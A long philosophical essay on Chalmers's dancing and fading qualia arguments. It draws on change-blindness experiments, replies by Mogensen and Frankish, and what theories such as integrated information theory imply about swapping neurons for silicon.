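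All nine people who were shown one of the instant color changes missed it. The change covered 1.7 percent of the picture and was fairly large in color, but it hardly altered the contrast between the object and its surroundings. Simons and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes miss even instant color changes when the contrast stays nearly the same. If so, ordinary color changes are easy to notice partly because they usually change the contrast too.

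In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) used much larger changes. In their 20-second videos, a large area in the middle of the scene, such as the floor of a room, changed color over 16 seconds, in some cases from yellow to orange. The online participants knew that some things in the video might change, and three small things did change quickly. Of 417 people in one experiment, 403 did not mention the large change when asked what they had noticed.

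This is the closest of these experiments to the dancing qualia case in one respect, because the changing area was in the center of the picture and people could look straight at it. But the change was slow, and nobody had told them to watch the color of the floor.

*The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) reports an experiment on how much color people notice in everyday vision. In it, 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes as they looked around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal. In the fifth scene, the color slowly drained from everything outside a circle centered on their gaze, and the surroundings stayed gray for the last 8 seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had noticed anything different about the colors.

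The circle had one of four sizes, each tested on 40 people. When it extended 10 degrees from the point of gaze, covering less than 5 percent of the visual field, 30 percent of people noticed nothing. This rose to 50 percent at 17.5 degrees, 65 percent at 25 degrees and 83 percent at 32.5 degrees. When the experimenters showed participants the effect afterward, all of them could see the gray, and those who had missed it were astonished.

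Cohen and colleagues also told 20 people to watch for the loss of color. These people could detect it much farther out, to about 37.5 degrees on average. Attention made a large difference, but a circle of that radius still covers less than a third of what people normally have in view.

An experiment on swapped colors comes closer to the inversion in Chalmers's gap. Discover Magazine describes a study by Cohen and Rubenstein in which people saw photographs whose outer parts were either gray or had altered hues. The altered hues were as hard to spot as the gray. When people looked for faces in the center, 75 percent missed the distortion, compared with 40 percent when they only judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The face task probably drew more attention to the center.

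Unattended colors can therefore be badly wrong without people noticing, as Chalmers allows. But these experimenters changed the light reaching the eye, so the results do not show that a change of material alone could alter the experience.

### Whether experience is rich or sparse

Suppose someone is looking at a picture of a street and doesn't notice when one of the cars turns from red to green during a flicker. Their experience of the car's color may still have changed from red to green. Or they may have had no definite experience of its color, so nothing in their experience changed. A third possibility is that they saw both colors, and so saw the difference between them, without judging that there was one.

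The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a view of the last kind, based on a distinction between seeing a thing and seeing that something is the case. Someone who looks carefully at two clusters of dots, identical except that one has an extra dot, sees every dot, including the one that makes the clusters different. Yet they may still think the clusters are the same. For Dretske, this person is conscious of the difference without being conscious that there is a difference.

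A critic of Chalmers can describe the switch in the same way. The subject experiences red and then blue but fails to judge that they differ. This makes the failure sound less strange, since people often see a difference without judging that there is one. But one dot among many is easy to overlook, and the person can find it by counting. The change from red to blue affects the whole apple, which is the only thing the subject is attending to, and no amount of checking would reveal it.

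The philosopher Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, uses the picture of the car to argue against qualia. If the driver's side now produces green qualia, he reasons, then people can be wrong about their own qualia, since the viewer has not noticed the change. If it still produces red qualia, then qualia change only after the viewer has noticed the new color. This gets the order backwards, because qualia were supposed to enable people to notice colors.

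His argument works against anyone who thinks people can never be wrong about their qualia. Step 5 makes a weaker claim that allows for mistakes about a car the viewer is not attending to, so Chalmers can accept that the viewer's qualia changed without the viewer noticing.

Frankish thinks the apparent richness of experience is an illusion. If you stare straight ahead while a friend holds up an object far off to one side, you will struggle to say what it is or what color it has. Yet most people assume that their visual field is colorful and detailed right to the edges. Their eyes normally move to whatever they want to know about, so they mistake information that is available for information they already have. Frankish thinks the illusion consists of these false beliefs and expectations, and that there is no rich inner picture causing it.

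If he is right, experience is less detailed than people think, so change blindness provides no examples of large unnoticed changes in experience. People are still making a serious mistake about their own minds, but it mainly concerns what lies outside attention.

The experiments do not settle whether experience is rich or sparse. In *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, Rensink (2018) says that some readers wrongly took the flicker study to show that vision involves only sparse representations. He writes that change blindness shows that people have a limited ability to represent change, but reveals little about how much of an unchanging scene they represent. He thinks that the early stages of vision represent a scene densely, but that without attention this information disappears or is replaced within a few hundred milliseconds.

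Frey and colleagues found something similar in people who had missed the slow color change. After the video, a cover hid the picture. Participants then saw the colored area again and said whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover. With a plain gray cover, they accepted the final color more often than the original one. With a busy cartoon as the cover, they accepted both about equally often, but were less likely to accept a very different color. Frey and colleagues conclude that people had a detailed but fragile record of the recent colors and a coarser one that lasted longer. So the brain had tracked the change to some extent. It is harder to say whether experience had too, because a record in the brain need not be conscious.

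The virtual-reality experiment has the same limitation. Perhaps people were aware of the gray surroundings and immediately forgot them, or were aware of them in a way they could not report. Cohen and colleagues admit that it may be logically impossible to rule out either possibility with questions asked afterward. They think people were unaware of the gray, because it would be surprising if anyone saw the color vanish from most of their visual field and forgot it at once.

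Some researchers think that the visual system fills in part of what seems to be missing. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) review this work in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* and argue that false beliefs alone cannot explain why vision seems rich. In one of their experiments, people judged the tilt of a pattern in the center of vision and of another 30 degrees away, with the contrast adjusted so that they did equally well at both. If people generally overestimated their peripheral vision, they should have been more confident about the outer pattern, but they were more confident about the central one. When people had to recognize whole scenes, a task that suits peripheral vision, they were more confident about what they saw in the periphery.

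Beatson and colleagues also discuss the uniformity illusion. When people keep their eyes on the center of certain patterns, the outer part gradually comes to look like the center, although the screen has not changed. In a 2026 experiment by Otten and colleagues, the center then changed to match the original outer part, so the whole screen really was uniform. Many people kept seeing the outer part as it had appeared in the illusion.

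The uniformity illusion is better evidence for filling in than the confidence ratings are. Someone can doubt their judgment of a tilted pattern and still believe that their whole visual field is full of color. In the illusion, the outer part of the visual field takes on a particular wrong appearance for several seconds, which is hard to explain as a general belief that detail is available on demand.

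Memory may also help people notice missing color. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 12 people studied five scenes. Before the final test, half of them saw an adjacent part of the scene and half saw plain gray. The rate of noticing the missing color was 33 percent in the first group and zero in the second, which is two people against none if each person counts once. If two of the 12 people noticed, both would be in the first group by chance about 23 percent of the time, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study.

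### From the experiments to the switch

Schwitzgebel uses change blindness to weaken the intuition behind step 5. People sometimes fail to notice that a new person is in front of them in the middle of a conversation, though such a failure would seem absurd. He thinks this should make us less confident that nobody could miss a radical change in experience, especially in a scenario as strange as the switch. He grants that the real failures may be less severe, that many of them depend on inattention, and that they involve substantial changes in experience only if experience is relatively rich.

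The history of the flicker study supports his warning about intuition. According to Rensink, some reviewers thought the effect was impossible because they believed an observer would always notice a large enough change. If vision researchers could be so wrong about the kind of change they study, the feeling that dancing qualia are absurd may be weak evidence by itself. Chalmers does better to rely on cases where people have noticed changes.

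Change blindness is still a poor model of what happens when the surgeon flips the switch. People in the flicker experiments found a change quickly if they had been told where to look, and everyone in the virtual-reality experiment could see the gray once the experimenters showed it to them. But no hint would help Chalmers's subject. Even if the surgeon announced that the apple was about to turn blue, the subject would watch closely and report that it had stayed red.

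The experiments also work by hiding a signal. When a car on a screen turns from red to green, the light reaching the eye changes, and so does activity in the visual system. A gray screen or a very slow transition keeps this activity from attracting attention. Frey and colleagues mention evidence that unnoticed changes can still affect pupil size and where people look. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to detecting a change without awareness, and Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri test such claims against strict criteria. Switching between the circuits produces no such signal, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly what the neural circuit would have sent.

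This difference makes the experiments weak evidence that dancing qualia are possible. It also weakens the everyday evidence against them, as Schwitzgebel suggested with his model of the introspection module, because the changes people ordinarily notice come with such a signal.

The experiments support step 5 for ordinary changes. People usually notice a large, sudden change in full view, and they find even a masked change quickly when they know which object to watch. The people who missed sudden color changes did not know which object's color to watch. But these experiments all altered what reached the eyes, so they cannot show whether someone would notice a change in experience that left the brain's processing the same.

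Change blindness experiments also show how much "full attention" requires. The subject has to attend to the apple's color and remember it, not just look at the apple or think about it. Rensink reports that people can see only about four items, or groups of items, change at a time. The subject could attend to the apple and a few things beside it, so a single flip of the switch could test only a small part of what they see.

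## How dancing qualia differ from fading qualia

Chalmers's fading qualia argument has no switch, and its subject is wrong about far more than the color of an apple. Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of a human brain has no experience. In a series of brains with progressively more silicon, experience must then either vanish at a single small replacement, which he finds bizarre, or fade gradually. If it fades, Joe, whose brain is half neurons and half silicon, would have faded experiences at a basketball game. Someone with an ordinary brain would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear loud fans and perhaps have a throbbing headache. Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. But his brain functions the same way as the ordinary one, so he admires the bright red uniforms, complains about the noise and sincerely judges that his experience is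 vivid. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about his own experience, so he rejects the supposition that the silicon brain has none.

Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person responds less and doesn't believe they are wide awake. Joe's experience has faded even though he can still do everything he could with an ordinary brain.

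| | Fading qualia | Dancing qualia |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition to refute | The silicon brain has no experience | The silicon brain has a different experience, or none |
| What the argument would rule out | Absent qualia | Inverted qualia and absent qualia |
| The subject's mistake | A standing misjudgment: Joe calls tepid pink bright red | A missed change: red turns to blue and the subject does not notice |
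| Who is involved | A series of separate beings | One subject, before and after a flip |

### Standing mistakes and missed changes

Critics can find a precedent for Joe's mistake more easily than for a missed change from red to blue. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, cites the disagreement over whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes. If experience is sparse, people who call it rich are making a lasting mistake about how much they experience, much as Joe does. The match is imperfect because Joe is wrong even about the uniforms he is watching. The precedent also doesn't help against the dancing qualia argument, where Schwitzgebel relies on change blindness and his model of the introspection module.

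We also have less evidence that people are right about how vivid their experience is than that they notice when it changes. According to a post on the blog Vacchablogga, our main evidence of what people experience is their reports, and we can't use those reports to show that the reports are accurate. This problem affects both arguments, but it is worse for the fading one. When a light turns from red to blue and people say so, their reports at least match an event that others can observe. We have no comparable way to check whether an experience someone has always called vivid is in fact faint.

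On the other hand, anyone who accepts that Joe is possible will find it harder to rule out that we are all like Joe than that our own qualia are dancing. A person's brain states are similar from one moment to the next, which is a reason to expect steady qualia. But neurons could steadily produce less detailed experiences than people judge themselves to have, from birth to death. Evolution wouldn't favor accurate judgments about experience either, according to Vacchablogga, since a creature that makes them has no more offspring than a functionally identical one that doesn't.

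If an experience can itself fill a slot in a person's concept, as Chalmers suggested in 2003, Joe could think "I am experiencing this" and be right, because tepid pink would fill the slot. We can avoid this difficulty by replacing one person's neurons over time and assuming only that their brain organization determines whether they judge that their experience has changed. The fading argument still works with this weaker assumption, according to Vacchablogga. But Joe's mistake then also becomes a failure to notice a change, and people often miss slow changes like this one.

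### Why fading cannot refute inverted qualia

Suppose the person with the silicon brain sees blue where the person with the neural brain sees red. People with the brains in between might see purples, or colors no human has ever seen. Chalmers points out that there is nothing wrong with this. Their inversions are merely milder than the one at the far end. Each person uses "red" for the experience that red things usually give them, so each is right to call the apple red. They are also right when they say that two shades look different to them or that an experience is intense.

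Suppose an ordinary person can tell ten red paint chips apart by eye. A person with inverted qualia sees ten different blues and is right about every comparison. Joe, whose qualia have faded, can also sort the chips correctly, but he might experience only four different shades of pink. When he says two neighboring chips look different to him, he may be wrong.

These lost distinctions matter more to the argument than the faintness. If Joe's experience were fainter but just as varied, he might use "vivid" to mean only the kind of experience that bright things usually give him, and he would then be right to call his experience vivid. Chalmers argues that the distinctions could not all survive until experience disappears, because their vanishing together would be another sudden disappearance.

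A subject who undergoes the switch can be right to call the apple red both before and after it, but is wrong to judge that the apple looks the same as before. The series does not involve this mistake.

### From vivid to tepid and back

Chalmers also uses the switch against absent qualia. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he omits the fading argument and applies the switch both to an isomorph with different experiences and to one with none.

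Suppose we rate the vividness of the ordinary person's experience at 100 and the silicon brain's at 0. As with red and blue, at least one of ten equal replacements must make a noticeable difference, provided the whole range is wide enough. Perhaps vividness is 70 when silicon makes up 40 percent of the brain and 30 when it makes up half. The surgeon takes the person at 40 percent, installs the silicon circuit that would bring the share to half as a backup, and switches back and forth between it and the neural circuit it copies. The uniforms the person sees go from fairly vivid to tepid and back, but the person keeps saying that they look bright red.

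The dancing qualia argument avoids some of the trouble with Joe, the subject of the fading qualia argument. The person's mistake is about a difference between two of their own experiences, so a defender doesn't have to say how vivid an experience must be to be correctly called "vivid". If the distinctions between shades also come and go, ten paint chips look like ten colors at one moment and four at the next.

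However, the argument assumes that experience fades. Someone might hold instead that experience stays fully vivid until silicon makes up half the brain and then disappears. The only noticeable step in the series would then be from vivid experience to none, and the switch would turn experience on and off.

### Switching experience off

Chalmers considers an on-off switch when he argues that experience would not suddenly disappear. If replacing one neuron with a chip could end experience, a surgeon could make a whole field of experience disappear and return by switching between the two. He finds this implausible, if not entirely bizarre.

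Switching a subject's experience off and on again may well be bizarre, but the subject's failure to notice doesn't make it more bizarre. As Mogensen observes, nobody is there during the gap to notice it. Suppose the surgeon switches experience off for ten seconds while the subject looks at an apple. The subject goes on describing a red apple, but there is no experience to misdescribe. Chalmers himself says that in a system with no experience there is, in a sense, nobody in there to be wrong.

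When experience returns, the subject might still wrongly believe they were conscious throughout. People usually learn that they have been unconscious from a jump in the time on a clock or a gap in memory. Here the brain has kept storing information about the apple, so the subject will seem to remember looking at it for ten seconds. This memory of experience is false, but such an error is much easier to accept than failing to notice a change while attending to it.

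Suppose the switch turned off only the subject's visual experience, so that they still heard the fans and felt the seat. Someone would still be there, seeing nothing but sincerely insisting that the uniforms are bright red. This is at least as hard to accept as an unnoticed change from red to blue, so the reply that nobody is there works only when all experience stops.

| The switch alternates between | Is the subject conscious in both positions? | What the subject misses |
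|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Yes | A change of color |
| Vivid and tepid | Yes | A loss of brightness and detail |
| Seeing and hearing, and hearing alone | Yes | The loss of all visual experience |
| Experience and no experience | No | Nothing during the gap; afterward, that there was a gap |

Someone who believes that silicon brains have no experience can therefore avoid dancing qualia by saying that all experience disappears at once. Chalmers needs a separate objection to sudden disappearance, as he does in the fading argument. Switching to a chip makes the disappearance more dramatic but doesn't supply that objection.

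### Chalmers's change of mind

In 1995, Chalmers thought that dancing qualia were an even stronger case against absent qualia than fading qualia. He repeated this in *The Conscious Mind*, where he described dancing qualia as "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept." He thought an opponent might accept that some beings are out of touch with their experience, but would find it much harder to accept that someone could miss a change so sudden and striking.

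Chalmers later reversed this ranking and now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two, according to Mogensen, who cites a note on page 24 of Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*. Mogensen does not give Chalmers's reason.

The later ranking is well supported when the target is absent qualia. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so his case doesn't require anyone to survive the exchange of a circuit or to remember an earlier experience. The beings in the series are separate individuals, so the case also isn't subject to any limit on how much of the brain a surgeon can exchange at once.

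The fading argument also extends more easily to unusual isomorphs. Chalmers already acknowledged in 1996 that the dancing argument leaves a few more loopholes, including ones about speed and history. The fading argument uses a series of separate beings, which can differ in both speed and history. To reach Block's population of China, Chalmers imagines expanding a silicon brain until it is many miles across and slowing it down. People then replace the chips one at a time. He can ask whether each system along the way is conscious and whether it is wrong about its experience, without connecting it to a human brain.

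However, the dancing argument involves a more striking mistake, and people's everyday ability to notice changes supports it better. Only the dancing argument bears on inverted qualia. Even if Chalmers is right to prefer the fading argument against absent qualia, he needs the dancing argument to show that a silicon brain would have the same experiences as a neural one, not just some experiences.

### Mogensen's vague brains

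In Mogensen's reply to the fading argument, Joe never experiences tepid pink. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the ordinary person's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place.

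For example, suppose the reasonable cutoffs for counting as a "brain" are spread evenly between 40 and 70 percent neurons. A system with 80 percent neurons counts as a brain under every cutoff and has the vivid experience. A system with 30 percent counts under none and has no experience. Joe, with 50 percent, counts under a third of them. Nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about their experience.

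Chalmers relies on the observation that conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately. Joe is not a clear exception, because he is not clearly conscious. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases, but Mogensen finds a sharp line hard to believe, given how gradually conscious animals evolved from single cells. He adds that ruling out borderline cases in advance comes close to assuming that consciousness isn't a kind of brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is plainly vague.

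The reply also has to cover the case where a surgeon replaces all the neurons that handle vision before any others. One might expect the patient to lose only visual experience, while still claiming to see. Mogensen avoids this result with a holistic view, on which activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern of the right kind. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, visual experience remains along with everything else. Chalmers also accepts a holistic view of experience, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to this part of the reply.

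Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, a single replacement turns a brain into something else, and a vivid experience disappears suddenly. To make this less strange, Mogensen imagines repeatedly writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise represent bright uniforms until the brain activity that carries it no longer counts as an experience. Mogensen adds that when people try to attend to their experience, they mostly end up attending to what it represents, such as the blue of the sky. If what is represented stays the same, it would not be surprising for Joe to notice nothing.

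### Whether the reply works against the switch

Mogensen's reply handles the switch between vivid and tepid experience well, because on this view nobody in the series has a tepid experience. With the numbers above, exchanging a tenth of the brain might take someone from 60 percent neurons to 50 percent. They would then count as having a brain on one-third of the possible lines instead of two-thirds, with no definite change from one experience to another. If the possible lines were much closer together, a single flip might take the subject from definite experience to none, but then there would be no subject left who could fail to notice the change.

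A switch between red and blue is harder to deal with. Mogensen designed his reply to defend the view that silicon brains have no experience, not the view that they see blue. Someone who holds the second view can borrow his ideas, but the subject is supposed to be conscious in both positions of the switch, so the reply that worked for Joe is unavailable. Vagueness would have to apply to the color alone. There would be something it is like for the subject to look at the apple, but no fact about whether it is like seeing red or like seeing blue. This is stranger than an ordinary borderline color, because a purple still looks a definite way when we hesitate over whether to call it "red" or "blue."

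Holism is more useful to the critic. If the color of an experience depends on the material of the whole pattern, replacing a small area of the visual cortex might leave the apple looking red. In that case, the surgeon could not change the subject's experience from red to blue by replacing only the color circuits. But if the silicon brain sees blue, the color still has to change somewhere in the series. A holist who thinks it changes at a definite point has to accept that replacing one small circuit there would turn red into blue. The surgeon would install the switch at that point. To avoid this, the holist would have to say that the color is indeterminate over a stretch of the series, and accept the strange consequence just described.

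The handwriting comparison applies differently here. Suppose the writer keeps the sentence the same but changes from red ink to blue. A reader thinking about the socks might not notice. Perhaps the switch between circuits similarly changes the quality of the subject's experience without changing what it represents, and the subject misses the change because they are attending to the apple.

This depends on how the blue experience represents the apple. If it represents the apple as blue, what it represents has changed along with its quality, and the comparison with the ink fails. If it still represents the apple as red, the critic has to explain what makes the experience blue. Even if the critic can do that, a reader who cares about the ink can see that it has changed, whereas the subject of Chalmers's experiment could not notice the change in their experience, however carefully they tried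 to attend to it.

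## What theories of consciousness say about the switch, and what running it would show

According to Chalmers, every theory of consciousness must eventually address the dancing qualia scenario, and some will handle it better than others. The table shows what several theories imply about two versions of it. In the chip version, the surgeon switches from the neurons that handle color to silicon chips that copy them one for one. In the radio version, a conventional computer simulates those neurons and exchanges signals with the rest of the brain by radio.

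| Theory | What determines the experience | Chip version | Radio version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive functionalism | Functional state | No change | No change |
| Global workspace theory | Wide availability of information in the brain | No change | No change |
| Illusionism | Nothing, since there are no qualia | Nothing to change | Nothing to change |
| Nonreductive functionalism | Functional organization, by natural law | No change | No change, if the simulation has the same organization |
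| Integrated information theory | Physical cause-and-effect structure | Little or no change, if the chips have the same structure | Color experience probably disappears |
| Local recurrence theories | Feedback within the visual system | No change | Depends on whether simulated feedback counts |
| Biological views about neurons | Chemistry of the neurons | May change | May change |
| Biological views about organisms | Life of the whole organism | Probably no change | Probably no change |

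On all these theories, the subject keeps calling the apple red, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals. The theories differ on whether the switch changes the subject's experience without the subject noticing.

### Theories on which nothing changes

Reductive functionalists hold that an experience of red is just a functional state. Flipping the switch preserves that state, so on their view the apple looks red throughout, and dancing qualia are a contradiction. They must therefore accept that the look of red is nothing more than its causal role.

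Chalmers rejects this view and does not claim that his argument supports it. Even if dancing qualia were contradictory, he points out, it would follow only that if one system with a certain organization sees red, every other system with that organization does too. We know that brains have experiences at all from our own case, not from logic.

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a mechanism, the workspace, that selects some information and makes it available throughout the brain, for example to memory and speech. The same information about color reaches the workspace whichever circuit is active. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it appears possible to build such mechanisms into conventional computers.

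Illusionists, such as Frankish, deny that people have qualia. On their view, there are only the brain's responses to the apple and the subject's judgments about it, and the flip changes neither. This resolves the puzzle easily, but most people would say they can find the look of red in their experience just by looking at an apple.

On Chalmers's view, nonreductive functionalism, the apple keeps looking red through the switch because a law of nature, the principle of organizational invariance, requires it. Chalmers accepts that this principle is not basic enough to be a fundamental law, and he hopes a deeper theory will someday explain it. Until then, he has to accept a law that we have no reason to expect from known physics.

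Chalmers's view also makes the subject's accuracy depend on this law. The subject correctly reports that the apple still looks red, but the same brain processes would have produced the same report under a different law. Chalmers thus uses the accuracy of people's judgments about experience to support the law, and needs the law to explain that accuracy.

### How integrated information theory works

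According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), two systems can behave identically but differ in experience. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ), the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate.

Moon and Pae (2018) explain how to calculate Φ in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. The calculation starts with how far a system's present state narrows down its possible past and future states. It then measures how much of this information is lost when the connections between the system's parts are cut. Φ is based on the cut that loses the least information, so it is zero if some cut loses none. According to the theory, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious, and the pattern of causes and effects within it determines what its experience is like.

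Two small counters can show why Φ depends on more than behavior. Each has two parts, A and B, and a lamp that lights at every fourth step. In the binary counter, B changes at every step, and A changes whenever B was 1. In the ring counter, A takes B's previous value, and B takes the opposite of A's previous value.

| Step | Binary counter: A, B | Ring counter: A, B | Lamp on either counter |
|---|---|---|---|
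| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Off |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | On |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |

Both counters cycle through four states, and nobody watching the lamps could tell them apart. But in the binary counter, B does not depend on A, so cutting A's influence on B makes no difference, and the pair has a Φ of zero. In the ring counter, each part depends on the other, so every cut makes some difference and Φ is above zero.

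*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) similarly compares three small networks that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states but differ in cause-and-effect structure. Under IIT, even two networks with the same degree of integration could therefore differ in experience.

These examples do not yet conflict with Chalmers's principle. The two counters are not functional isomorphs at the level of A and B, because A affects B in only one of them. They also differ in wiring, not material. IIT does not tie consciousness to any particular material, and *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* quotes Tononi as saying that a mechanism that integrates information will be conscious "no matter whether it is organic or not."

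In the chip version of the switch, IIT may therefore lead to the same conclusion as Chalmers's argument. If each chip affects its neighbors just as the neuron did, the structure is the same at the level of neurons. But this result isn't guaranteed, because IIT locates consciousness at whatever scale Φ is highest, and a chip has many small parts of its own. If Φ peaked at the scale of transistors, the silicon circuit could have a very different structure from the neural one.

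### Dancing qualia as an objection to IIT

The radio version is a bigger problem because Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing." A transistor's next state depends on only a few other transistors, so they expect the computer to break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, whatever program it runs.

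*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it with full functional equivalence. By IIT's measures, the two would not have the same experience, regardless of what the simulated network does.

*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) argues that this makes IIT vulnerable to the dancing qualia argument. Cerullo imagines tiny robots that can switch neurons off and take over their connections, while a distant computer does the processing and sends the results by radio. If IIT is right, switching groups of neurons off and on should make parts of the person's experience vanish and return, even though the person behaves normally.

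Cerullo assigns the combined system a Φ of zero, which fits a case where the computer has taken over the entire brain. If it has taken over only the color circuit, the rest of the brain is still highly integrated, so IIT suggests that the subject stays conscious but loses what the color neurons contributed, and the apple looks colorless instead of blue. The subject still sees the apple's shape and hears the surgeon's voice, so nobody can reply that there is no subject to notice the loss.

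Whether this violates Chalmers's principle depends on whether the simulation has the same functional organization as the neurons. Chalmers would say it can. He imagines people taking over the jobs of neurons and then each covering more of them, until one person does all the work and keeps a written record of every neuron's state. Chalmers thinks this system has experiences if the records affect one another in the right pattern, even if they do so through that one person. A computer's processor does much the same job as the person. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, IIT instead holds that causal power depends on a system's physical connections, not on what it can run virtually at a higher level.

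According to Moon and Pae, defenders of IIT have two ways to respond, and neither works. Defenders could say that the subject would notice the change, but noticing requires new processing in the brain, and there is none. Or they could accept dancing qualia as a surprising truth. Moon and Pae object that IIT is too untested to justify rejecting a strong intuition, especially since its own starting points, such as the unity of experience, are supposed to be self-evident.

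Tononi is unlikely to give up IIT because of dancing qualia, since he has accepted stranger results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi replied that such a grid could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) defends IIT by arguing that consciousness is not a function the brain performs, and so gives no reason to expect experience and behavior to change together.

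Moon and Pae also claim that IIT undermines itself. It starts from each person's certainty of being conscious, but if people's judgments about their experience can fail to match it, they could be wrong when they judge that they are conscious. This objection is too strong. A dreaming person may be convinced of being awake, but people who are awake can still know that they are. Similarly, a conscious person might know that they are conscious even if an unconscious duplicate would say the same thing. But defenders of IIT cannot treat a person's statement that they are conscious as evidence that they are.

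In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan (2015) challenges IIT in a similar way. He imagines a switch that transfers the work of Tononi's whole brain to a computer simulation and back. Someone tortures the simulated Tononi, who screams and begs for mercy but, according to IIT, feels nothing. Once he is back on his own neurons, Tononi remembers terrible pain. He can consistently say that the memory is false. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before he returns. If Tononi believes his theory, he should have no reason to refuse, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would agree.

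Tononi could refuse the money and still accept IIT, because even if he were 95 percent confident in it, he would face a one-in-twenty chance of real torture. The whole-brain switch also poses less of a problem for IIT than a switch that removes only color, because it removes the conscious subject.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), which favors IIT, proposes choosing the theory that best explains consciousness in healthy adults, whose experiences are not in doubt. That is a reasonable test, but the usual evidence does not yet favor IIT over functional theories. For example, removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, which Tononi attributes to the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Cerullo suggests that the cerebellum's function, mainly coordinating movement, may not be the kind that produces consciousness. He also invents a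 theory about information traveling in loops and shows that it makes the same predictions as IIT about the cerebellum and about patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

### Feedback and biology

When someone looks at an apple, signals travel forward through the visual areas of the brain, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Local recurrence theories, such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, hold that this feedback makes vision conscious, whether or not the information reaches the systems for thought and speech. If so, people could have experiences they do not report.

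On local recurrence theories, a silicon circuit that copies the neurons one for one, including the feedback among them, preserves the subject's experience of red. Schwitzgebel accordingly groups these theories with functionalist ones in his 2026 book *AI and Consciousness*. If the surgeon instead installed a circuit that produced the right outputs without any feedback, then on these theories the subject might lose the color experience and still call the apple red, but that circuit would not be a functional isomorph of the neurons.

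Local recurrence theories thus weaken step 5 of Chalmers's argument, because they give a reason to think that experience can occur without a judgment about it. They don't support the supposition he wants to refute, since they give no reason to think that silicon would make a difference to experience. Moon and Pae take a middle position. They accept that people have experiences they do not actually access, but find it unintelligible that someone could have an experience they could never access. On their view, step 5 survives, because the subject of the switch has no way of accessing the change.

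Biological naturalists claim that consciousness requires a living substrate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses this claim at length in a forthcoming article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The claim's implications for the switch depend on which part of biology matters for consciousness.

If color experience depends on the chemistry of the neurons that handle color, as one version of Block's view holds, flipping the switch may well change the subject's experience. The subject could not know that it had changed, and anyone who holds this view has to accept dancing qualia or find a fault in another step of the argument.

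Other biological views concern the whole organism. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that only a living system that actively maintains itself can be a subject of experience. Someone with a small silicon circuit in their head is still a living organism, so flipping the switch need not change anything. Unless the view also includes an account of what makes an experience red, it does not imply that the switch would produce dancing qualia. But it does imply that an artificial system at the far end of the series has no experience, so its defenders still have to explain what happens between the two ends, perhaps along the lines of Mogensen's holism.

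The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon could reproduce everything neurons do. Even if they are right, that would not refute Chalmers's principle, which says only that if a system had the same functional organization as a brain, it would have the same experiences.

### What the subject's report would show

Chalmers thinks a surgeon could in principle perform the experiment on him, but he sees no point in it because he already knows he would report a constant shade of red. He adds that the experiment would make him even more convinced that organization determines qualia. It would not be a proof, he says, but "the evidence will be hard to seriously dispute."

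Critics reply that the subject's report cannot favor either side, because both sides predict it with certainty. If the silicon circuit is a functional isomorph of the neural one, the subject will report constant red whether the experience stays red or turns blue.

The critics are right about the dispute over material, but the experiment would provide evidence about something else. Suppose an observer starts with the probabilities in the table and then watches the subject behave normally through many flips.

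| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of normal behavior | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips do the neurons' job, and the experience stays the same | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| The chips do the neurons' job, but the experience changes | 30% | 100% | 37.5% |
| The chips cannot do the neurons' job | 20% | 0% | 0% |

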